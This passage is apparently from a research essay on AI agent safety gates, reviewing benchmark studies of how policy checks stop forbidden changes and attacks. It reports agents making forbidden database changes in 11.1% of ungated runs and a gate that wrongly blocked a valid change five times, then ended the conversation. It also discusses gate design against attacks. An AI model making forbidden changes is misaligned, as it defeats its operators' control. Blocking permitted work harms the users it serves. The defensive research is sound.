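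A gate with too little information can do harm by blocking valid changes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested gates in which a language model reviews each proposed change to a database. In customer service tasks from τ²-bench, agents without gates made a forbidden change in 11.1% of runs, and the gates did not significantly reduce this. In one run, an order's status appeared 950 characters into a tool's response, but the gate passed only the first 800 characters to the reviewing model. The model therefore lacked the status, which no better rule could have supplied. The model rejected a valid change five times, and the gate then ended the conversation.

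### One precise rule

Simple checks can help a lot when they fit the task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied airline tasks from τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

When four added checks ran before a change to the database, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o-mini. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated.

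The next table shows how often each check blocked a change across their experiments. A block counts as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the change.

| Check | Needs the history of the run? | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking is eligible for cancellation | No | 161 | 161 |
| The agent has read the record it wants to change | Yes | 90 | 70 |
| The baggage change follows the allowance | No | 42 | 2 |
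| The number of passengers stays the same | No | 9 | 9 |

Almost all the improvement came from the cancellation check. Removing that check lowered the success rate, while removing the only check that uses history raised it slightly. This comparison isolates single rules, but covers only one rule about history and measures completed tasks instead of attacks. The count of wrong blocks may also make that rule look worse than it is, because it includes cases where the agent tries to make a necessary change without reading the record first and only has to read it and try again.

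The cancellation check also depends on past events, such as when the customer booked and whether any flights have departed. It doesn't need its own memory because the airline's database stores these facts. In one task, the user lies about the booking to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them. The checks helped because the gate read the database instead of relying on the user's story.

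Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on the same tasks they used to write them, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. The gain also depends on the tools. Similar checks produced no improvement in τ²-bench's shop, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes.

### Separating history from better information

These results support the objection that better observation and more specific rules explain much of the gain. In the ActPlane test, most of the lead came from seeing inside scripts and explaining denials. In the airline test, most of it came from one rule about a database's contents. Even the rule about unknown accounts could work without history if the gate fetched a list of past recipients from the bank.

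But a gate can't recognize some attacks without access to history. If a transfer is harmless after the user approves it but an attack otherwise, a rule that checks only the call can't distinguish the two cases. This example doesn't show how common such attacks are.

Results from LeanGuard, the gate with policies in Lean, give a rough idea of how often ordinary mistakes break rules about history. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,702 calls that it stopped on τ²-bench. In 411 of them (24%), a required earlier step was missing, such as verifying the customer's identity, though 164 of these broke only rules that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Another category includes 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed, and checking for confirmation also requires history. If the two groups don't overlap, 44% of the stopped calls broke a rule about history. The share among attacks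 could be quite different.

A cleaner experiment would give two gates the same events, error messages and rule author, but remove the stored history from one. That gate could treat every past condition as satisfied, which lets more attacks through, or as unsatisfied, which blocks more useful work. If history matters, the gate that keeps it should offer a better trade-off than either version without it.

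Such an experiment would need a benchmark with both attacks and real approvals, and it would have to count an attack as successful only if the gate let a malicious call through. AgentDojo doesn't always count this way. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a compiler that turns written policies into gates, reports 21 runs that AgentDojo marked as successful attacks despite the gate. In 19 of them, no malicious call had been carried out.
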